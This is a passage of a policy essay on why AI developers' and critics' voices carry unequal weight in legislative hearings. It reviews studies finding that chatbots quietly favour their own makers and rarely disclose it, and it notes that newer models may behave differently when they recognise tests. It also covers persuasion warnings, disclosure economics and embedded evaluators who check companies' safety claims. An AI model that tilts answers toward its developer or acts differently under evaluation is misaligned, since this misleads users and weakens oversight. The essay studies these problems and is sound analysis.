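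The researchers estimated how much more favourably each company's models treated stories about their own company than stories about others, adjusting for how bad each story was and how favourable each model was in general. On this measure of partiality, 1 would mean that a model was as favourable as possible to its own company and as harsh as possible to the rest, and 0 would mean no difference.

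| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

On the five-point scale, xAI's figure is about 0.6 points and OpenAI's is about 0.14. The evidence for the effect is very strong at the first four companies (p < 0.00001), and the other three show no sign of it. A user would struggle to notice a 0.14-point tilt in a single answer, but every copy of the model has the same tilt.

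Some of the answers sound like corporate lobbying. One news story covered OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data. When asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, DeepSeek's newest model in the test said no and added, "Regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic." Companies make a very similar argument when they want a high standard of evidence for new rules. Finke and Casper picked this example because it was unusually favourable, so it isn't typical.

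The researchers offer three explanations, which could all be partly right. A company might have trained or instructed its models to protect its reputation. Under Anthropic's published guidelines, for instance, Claude should be cautious about causing Anthropic reputational, legal or financial harm, but also even-handed on political subjects. The company might instead have caused the tilt by accident, perhaps by training on documents in which its employees describe it warmly. Or a model that can identify its developer might have come to protect it without anyone intending that.

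The results for Google, Meta and Alibaba count somewhat against the last explanation. If models favored their makers just because they knew who made them, those companies' models should have shown some sign of it too. Determining whether the bias came from deliberate training or arose by accident would require seeing how the companies train their models, and Finke and Casper have asked the companies to report on this.

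Simple errors of method don't seem to explain the result. The judging models showed no bias toward their own makers, and adjusting for each model's knowledge cutoff barely changed the estimates. Anthropic's models seemed to doubt bad news about Anthropic more than bad news about other companies. A keyword search flagged suspicion that a story was fabricated in 22% of their answers about Anthropic and 9% of those about other companies. Casper has argued publicly for more AI regulation, but the researchers registered their plan before running the test and published their code.

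At each of the four companies whose models showed a measurable tilt, the newest model tilted least. This may be progress or chance, but newer models are also better at recognising tests and may behave differently when they do.

The test compares how models treat their own company with how they treat the others, so it can't detect a bias that all of them share. If every model played down every AI company's scandals equally, each would score zero. A model that favors its own company also doesn't necessarily favor the industry. Grok, for example, may give a harsher answer about an OpenAI scandal than OpenAI's own models would. The effect is therefore more likely to protect each company from criticism by its own users than to protect developers as a group from regulation.

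### Company names in unrelated questions

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found a subtler form of partiality by changing only the company name in a question where it shouldn't matter. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no difference, and Google's Gemini was slightly less optimistic when the company was Google.

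Another test used posts by the critic Gary Marcus arguing that language models will not lead to artificial general intelligence. Each post tagged an AI company at the end, and the user asked how likely it was that any company would achieve it with language models. The newer Claude models gave higher estimates when the post tagged Anthropic. Claude may therefore be slightly less receptive to a critic's argument when it is addressed to Anthropic.

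The models mostly didn't disclose the bias. In the investment test, Claude's reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest, but rarely whether it had affected the estimate. In the test with Marcus's posts, it usually didn't mention a conflict. A user would have to ask the same question with several company names to find the bias.

Betley and colleagues say that many of these biases are small. They warn against using the tests to rank companies because they developed most of the tests on Claude, and so were more likely to end up with questions on which Claude does badly. This may help explain why OpenAI's models looked neutral in these tests and slightly partial in Finke and Casper's. The two studies also test different behaviors. A model may defend its maker against a damaging story and still give the same forecast whichever company the user mentions.

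A plain instruction can sometimes reduce an AI system's bias toward its developer's models. When Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade answers labelled as coming from different models, Anthropic's agent gave higher marks to answers labelled as Claude's than to ones labelled as GPT-4o's. Telling it to grade fairly removed this bias, but the same instruction didn't remove the bias in OpenAI's agent.

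### Warnings that weaken AI persuasion

In Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, a short warning reduced an AI's influence on people's political opinions by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). The study had 3,208 Americans discuss housing policy or one of 15 other political questions with a model that was trying to change their minds. Some first read the warning, a few sentences explaining that developers and users can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may show only one side of an issue. Telling people which way the model would argue added no detectable protection. The warning also didn't noticeably reduce their general trust in AI.

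The content of a warning about AI bias seems to matter. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. A stronger version added facts about Sam Altman's political donations or statements and a photograph of him with President Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever would bother the reader more. The stronger version reduced persuasion by 28% and the milder one by 23%. A neutral warning that AI systems may have biases, which their makers try to correct, had no effect.

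Orchinik and Rand's warning was general too, but it told people that the model might be trying to manipulate them. DiGiuseppe and Robison's neutral warning suggested only that the model might make mistakes. People seem to guard more against a motive to manipulate them than against possible mistakes. This fits the evidence, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive, since the label gives no information about motive.

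These warnings worked against good arguments as well as bad ones. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT explained the consensus view of economists under instructions to be truthful. People who had read the partisan warning wrote more and argued back harder, and so kept more of their mistaken beliefs. The share who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. Either side in the AI debate could use such a warning, whether or not it was true. A developer could tell voters that the chatbot its critics use to explain a bill has a political slant, and a critic could say the same about a developer's chatbot.

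The experiments tested a warning that people read just before a single conversation. People might stop noticing a warning that appeared every time. A model could also give the warning itself. In Finke and Casper's test, only two of the Claude models did this, sometimes mentioning that Anthropic had made them and telling users to be sceptical for that reason. The researchers suggest training models to do this. But such a disclosure might make people trust a chatbot more, as disclosures by human advisers sometimes do.

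### From a chat window to a hearing

The AI's advantage in these experiments came from writing a lot very quickly, which a witness can't do. A typical AI persuader sent about six and a half messages of 294 words each, or roughly 1,900 words. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute would need almost 13 minutes to say them, and a senator has five minutes for questions and answers together. When the AI had to keep to a human pace, it did only as well as a coached debater. But those debaters were typing, and people speak much faster than they type, so a skilled speaker might do better in person than the debaters did in a chat.

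Other differences probably make legislators harder to persuade than the participants were. Participants heard only one side, while most hearings include someone who disagrees. They did not know the persuader and had volunteered for a paid survey. They rated a policy minutes after the conversation, with no party leader or donor to consider. The AI's lead was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. A 5.4-point lead is still large, but senators and their staff know more about a bill in their own committee than most survey participants know about any policy.

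AI could influence a hearing by helping witnesses prepare. It can write a witness's statement and play a hostile senator in rehearsal, as a media coach would. This should help a professor who criticises AI developers more than a company executive, who already has people to help with preparation. But practising against AI didn't much help the elite debaters who tried it, and nobody knows how much it would help a professor with no training in debate.

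Committee staff also prepare by reading, and a staffer with one evening to learn a subject may now ask a chatbot to explain a bill and suggest questions for each witness. Reading a long answer is much closer to the experiments than listening to testimony is. One of the witnesses may work for the company that built the chatbot. Neither Finke and Casper nor Betley and colleagues tested that situation, and a slight bias would be hard for the staffer to spot, since it might be just one awkward question missing from the list.

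## Ways to correct for unequal advocates

If a chatbot leaves an awkward question off a staffer's list, a witness from the other side may still raise it. Each advocate leaves out whatever hurts her own case, so hearings and trials rely on her opponent, who has a reason to bring it up. Economists have worked out the conditions under which this leads a judge to the truth, and AI policy meets only some of them.

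### When opponents bring out the facts

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, studies a decision-maker whose only informants have a stake in her decision. These informants can leave things out but can't lie, unlike the company in the cheap-talk example. Suppose a company has scored a model's safety from 0 to 100, outsiders can check any score it publishes, and a committee knows that the score exists. A company with a score of 100 will publish it. Silence therefore means 99 or less, so a company with 99 will publish too, and so on down the scale. A committee that assumes the worst about any missing score learns every score. Economists call this unraveling, and *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) traces it to 1981 papers by Grossman and by Milgrom.

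Committees are often less sceptical than that. Milgrom and Roberts showed that a trusting committee can sometimes learn the facts too, if its informants' interests conflict enough. When the company hides a score of 20, a critic who knows the score will reveal it. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) summarises the result by saying that scepticism always forces full disclosure, while competition does so only in some cases.

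Critics have to know the facts, but in AI policy they usually don't. Someone also has to speak for every relevant interest, including that of job applicants whom a hiring tool unfairly rejected.

Scepticism doesn't make companies disclose every bad score when the committee isn't sure that a score exists. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a 1985 model by Dye in which a company may have no evidence and can't prove that it has none. Suppose every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the committee thinks there is a 50% chance that the company ran the test. A company with a score below about 41 does best to keep quiet, because the committee will treat a silent company as if it had scored 41. If the committee were 90% sure that the company had run the test, only companies with scores below about 24 would keep quiet. So a rule that made companies register their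 tests in advance would bring out some bad results even if it didn't require them to publish any.

Opposed claims also help when speakers can distort the truth. In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026), the listener rules out any possibility in which a speaker would have distorted the truth against his own leaning or by more than he could. Suppose the company can understate a hazard, and the critic can overstate it, by at most 0.2 on the earlier scale from 0 to 1. If the company says 0.4, the truth is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the critic says 0.7, it is between 0.5 and 0.7. Together, the claims place it between 0.5 and 0.6. But the committee has to know which way each speaker leans, and that can be hard to tell, as Altman's call for licensing in 2023 showed.

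### Why two partisans may search harder than one neutral

A committee could replace the advocates with one neutral investigator. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) shows why this can produce less evidence when the committee can't see how hard people searched and rewards them only through its decisions.

Suppose one piece of evidence may exist for stricter rules and another for looser rules. Each exists half the time, and anyone who looks for an existing piece finds it 80% of the time. The committee changes the law only if all the evidence it has points one way. An investigator who gets a bonus when the law changes has a 40% chance of earning it after searching on one side. Searching on the other side too raises this to only 48%, because the second finding often cancels the first. An advocate who gets a bonus when her own side wins raises her chance from 0 to 24% by searching, even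 if her opponent searches too. She therefore needs a bonus only a third as large as the one the investigator needs to search the second side.

Paying the neutral investigator when the law stays the same would work even worse, since she could earn the bonus by finding nothing. The problem shrinks if the committee can pay for each finding, or if investigators care about a reputation for thoroughness. Adding advocates doesn't always help either, since competition increases disclosure in some models and reduces it in others, according to *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020).

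### When one side can't afford to look

Now suppose there is evidence both for and against the testing bill. The table shows how often the committee hears each side if both find their evidence 80% of the time, and if the critics' budget lets them find theirs only 30% of the time.

| What the committee hears | Both sides find 80% | Critics find only 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides' evidence | 64% | 24% |
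| The developers' only | 16% | 56% |
| The critics' only | 16% | 6% |
| Neither | 4% | 14% |

The chance of hearing only one side rises from 32% to 62%, and that side is nearly always the developers'.

The committee can correct for part of this by considering how likely critics were to find evidence if it existed. Suppose the committee starts with even odds that the evidence exists. If critics who had an 80% chance of finding it present nothing, the probability that it exists falls to 17%. If they had only a 30% chance, the probability falls only to 41%. A committee that draws the same conclusion in both cases will decide that the poorer side has no case when there is a fair chance that the evidence exists and nobody could afford to look for it.

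An advocate with a smaller research budget can produce less evidence. This is a difference in evidence, but it leads to a persuasion asymmetry when a committee misreads the lack of findings, for example by assuming that there was nothing to find. The committee can correct this at no expense by asking witnesses what they looked for and what it would have cost to look further. Even if the committee then correctly estimates how likely a claim is to be true, it would learn much more from the missing study.

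### Panels and written questions

In the invented hearing, the senators came closer to the right answer after hearing a balanced panel than after hearing three executives and one professor, but they still got it wrong. Giving each side the same number of seats doesn't make the speakers equally skilled, and a panel may even hurt the less polished witness by letting listeners compare the witnesses.

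It's also unclear what a panel should balance. If nineteen experts in twenty agree, inviting one from each side misleads the audience about expert opinion. Critics of AI disagree among themselves, so a chair who had to invite "a critic" could pick the one who would cause the least trouble. The Senate's rule on minority witnesses avoids this by letting the minority party choose its own. The rule helps less when both parties are internally divided, as they are on AI.

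Written questions take away the advantage of quick, confident speech. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and trade committee, wrote to Anthropic about a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR had examined the company from the inside, and Anthropic had redacted parts of the report. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, replied a week later, refusing to give the committee an unredacted copy but conceding that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

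An executive with two minutes to answer could have evaded that question. But the committee still didn't get the evidence, and written answers favour organisations with staff to draft them. Written answers help most if committee staff collect each witness's main claims before the hearing and send them to the other witnesses for a reply. The professor would then have had a week, instead of 150 seconds, to answer the executive's four claims.

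### Experts who work for Congress

The Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress advisers who didn't represent any interested party, and outside academics didn't replace them after it closed. A similar office could compare a company's study with a critic's, which the senators in the hypothetical hearing did badly.

Such an office is politically vulnerable. Its opponents complained that its reports were slow and duplicated other agencies' work, and a new majority needed only one budget to get rid of it. Experts who know this have a reason to avoid conclusions that would anger the next majority. The problem Dewatripont and Tirole described also applies, though less strongly to salaried staff whose careers depend on careful work.

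Universities offer a cheaper substitute. In August 2026 Stanford's institute for human-centred AI ran a three-day course for congressional staff, with fifteen sessions taught mostly by academics on subjects from data and chips to energy and law (Stanford HAI, *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who had attended Schumer's forum, spoke in the session on governance. But the speakers at the second evening's dinner were Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia; Fei-Fei Li, who runs an AI company and teaches at Stanford; and Condoleezza Rice, who sits on the board of another AI company. The chairman of Google's parent company spoke on the last evening.

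The staff presumably learned a lot from the classes, and nothing suggests that the company speakers chose the syllabus. Still, the side that can attract a famous dinner guest has an advantage, and famous people in AI tend to have companies. The organisers printed the speakers' affiliations in the programme, but disclosure sometimes makes an audience trust a conflicted speaker more, and it works best when the speaker can give up the conflicting interest.

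### Predictions on the record

Committees could ask every witness for a few dated predictions with probabilities and publish the results later. The standard measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Suppose an executive gives a 95% chance that some major developer will withdraw a model from California within a year because of a new law, and a professor says 10%. If no developer does, the executive scores 0.90 and the professor 0.01.

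Under this score, a witness who sounds surer than she is does worse on average. If she believes a claim is 70% likely, she expects to score 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.25 by saying 90%.

Witnesses could refuse to make predictions, or make only safe ones that nobody would dispute. The outcomes may also be unknown until after the vote, if they are ever known, so a scored record would help more with the next bill than with the current one. Scoring predictions is more practical than it was in 2024, because companies and critics can now make predictions about existing state laws on advanced AI.

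Someone also has to show legislators the scores. In the weight-guessing experiments, people seldom checked an adviser's accuracy when checking had a small cost, so legislators probably wouldn't look up the scores on a public website. They would be more likely to notice a line in their staff's briefing memo giving the scores for a witness's last ten forecasts.

### Opponents who work together

Scientists who disagree sometimes design a study together, which stops each from dismissing the result afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar in 2024 with 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

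Neither group of experts moved much toward the other, and they expected the answer to one of their best questions to close only about 5% of the gap. So a legislator shouldn't expect bringing the experts together to settle the argument over extinction. The method looks more promising for narrower disputes, such as how long an outside test delays a release, where a joint study could produce an answer within a session of Congress. The organiser still has to decide who represents each side, and participants who compromise may lose standing with their own allies.

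### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies that build AI models often hold the most important evidence about them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can read the unpublished material and publish a conclusion. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, equipment and access similar to what its own risk teams have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can't veto their findings. But Anthropic can demand redactions in set categories,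 and it decides what falls into them.

The arrangement has already corrected a confident claim. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it was overconfident because it left out the doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but judged that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

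Readers can't check how METR reached its broader conclusions about the speed-up in AI R&D at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. But in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that the companies had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

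Redactions bring back the problem in Dye's model, because a committee can't assume the worst about a redaction when the company has a respectable reason for it, such as keeping trade secrets from rivals. METR's right to say which redactions mattered is valuable because it at least establishes that the evidence exists.

OpenAI announced its own programme in November and named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.

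In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that the assessors had very narrow scopes. Only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, she said, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme but judged that it fell short of Altman's pledge. He quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

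Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

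These doubts make a clean report weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw. If the evaluator would find and report such a flaw 80% of the time, a clean report cuts the chance to about 5%. If narrow access or friendship lowers the detection rate to 30%, a clean report only cuts it to about 15%. But a friendly evaluator has less reason to invent a problem, so a senator can give METR's disagreement with Anthropic close to full weight.

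Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards for access or reporting and no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses adopt AI, each expect to spend at least $1 billion on it over five years. Anthropic has promised a proposal on government support by 15 December. Public funding would weaken the companies' hold over evaluators, but a government that wanted good news about its own AI industry could also pressure them.

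Evaluators would help hearings most if they tested the specific claims that companies make. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and then report publicly. A senator could then ask an executive whether anyone outside the company had checked a statement. But embedded evaluators learn about models, and much of what executives say in hearings is about the effects of laws.

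### What critics can do alone

The professor in the invented hearing could prepare better without any action by Congress. She might have written, "Under certain conditions, external testing may potentially identify some categories of fault." After a rehearsal she could say, "Outside testers caught faults that the companies had missed. I'm about 80% sure they would do it again under this bill, and I don't know what it would cost." The second version is easier to follow and expresses at least as much doubt. It also shows the senators what she is unsure about, and forecasters whose confidence varies between claims tend to look more expert.

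A critic testifying opposite an AI executive at a Senate hearing can decide beforehand which of the executive's claims to correct if she has time for only one. Critics who agree can each make the same true point in their own words, because repetition makes true statements more believable, as it does false ones. When a critic cuts qualifications from her spoken testimony, a reasonable rule is to keep any that could change a senator's vote and put the rest in the written statement.

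Some critics may want to go further and sound as certain as the executives do. They can point to the earlier arithmetic, in which a senator who took the executive's tone at face value and undervalued the critic's hedges ended at 27% when 78% was warranted. If the critic also sounded sure nearly all the time, the senator would give both speakers the same ratio and end at 50%, which is closer to the warranted figure.

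But the senator would then end at 50% whichever side was right. A better senator, who weighed both speakers properly, would have reached 78% by listening to the careful critic, but gets only to 50% with a critic who always sounds sure, because the critic's manner no longer carries any information. Exaggeration helps with poor listeners but leaves good ones less informed, and it gives people less reason to learn to listen well.

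The gain is also probably smaller than in this example. Expressing certainty had only a slight effect in the large replication, and audiences turn against confident speakers they catch in a mistake. Other critics would lose credibility too, including discrimination researchers who never predicted a catastrophe.

A critic can check herself by asking whether she would have sounded just as sure if her study had come out the other way. Rehearsal, plain words and good examples are acceptable by this test because they make any finding easier to understand, but sounding certain whatever she found is not. Executives could ask themselves the same question.

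### Whether a correction takes sides

Someone who works for a developer might object that all these remedies assume critics deserve to do better. This is a fair objection to some of them. Paying for critics' research helps critics by design, and officials must decide which side is disadvantaged. They could easily get this wrong. In the 2026 elections, for example, safety-minded super PACs outspent the industry's, so a scheme to equalise election spending would have sent money to the industry's allies.

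Rules that apply equally to all speakers are easier to defend than rules that favor one side. A senator can ask both an executive and an activist for their evidence. Scored forecasts would have rewarded people who expected fast AI progress, including both developers and critics. If developers had the smaller research budget, the table of who gets heard would reverse, and the advice about silence would protect them.

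Neutral rules still have predictable effects. A rule that embeds evaluators in AI companies burdens only the developers, because they hold the hidden evidence, and people who expect that evidence to be damaging have a partisan reason to support it. That doesn't make the rule unfair. If the evidence is reassuring, evaluators would give outsiders a reason to believe the companies, which executives can't do just by sounding sure.

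Leaving things as they are also favours someone, usually whoever has more fame and staff. The objection that corrections favour one side is strongest when deciding who gets to take part. Milgrom and Roberts's result requires every relevant interest to be represented, and no formula determines whether that includes rejected job applicants, people who fear extinction, or start-ups that don't exist yet. Legislators will decide according to the laws they want. Letting each party name some of the witnesses, as Senate rules already allow, at least keeps one chair from deciding alone.
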